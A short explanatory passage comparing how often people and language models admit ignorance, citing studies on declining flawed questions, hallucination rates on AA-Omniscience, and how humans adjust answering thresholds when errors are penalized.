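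How often people and models admit ignorance depends on the setting, so no single figure describes either. People declined 91% of Wu and colleagues' flawed questions, but a third of Bishop's respondents gave an opinion on a law that didn't exist. Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined only 1% of the flawed questions about videos, the lowest share of the six models. Yet Claude 4.5 Haiku, a smaller model from the same generation, had the lowest hallucination rate in the first results from AA-Omniscience. A developer who has trained a model to decline obscure questions can't assume that it will also ask for clarification when a question is ambiguous, such as when it's unclear which cabinet somebody means.

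The best-supported difference is that people have adjusted more reliably than models, although the most capable models of late 2026 haven't taken the same tests. Koriat and Goldsmith's participants raised their threshold for answering when mistakes were penalized more heavily, and Cash and colleagues' participants lowered their estimates after performing poorly. People's adjustments aren't perfect either. Baldiga's participants skipped questions when any answer would have improved their expected score, and on familiar subjects people can feel sure of things that nobody could know.
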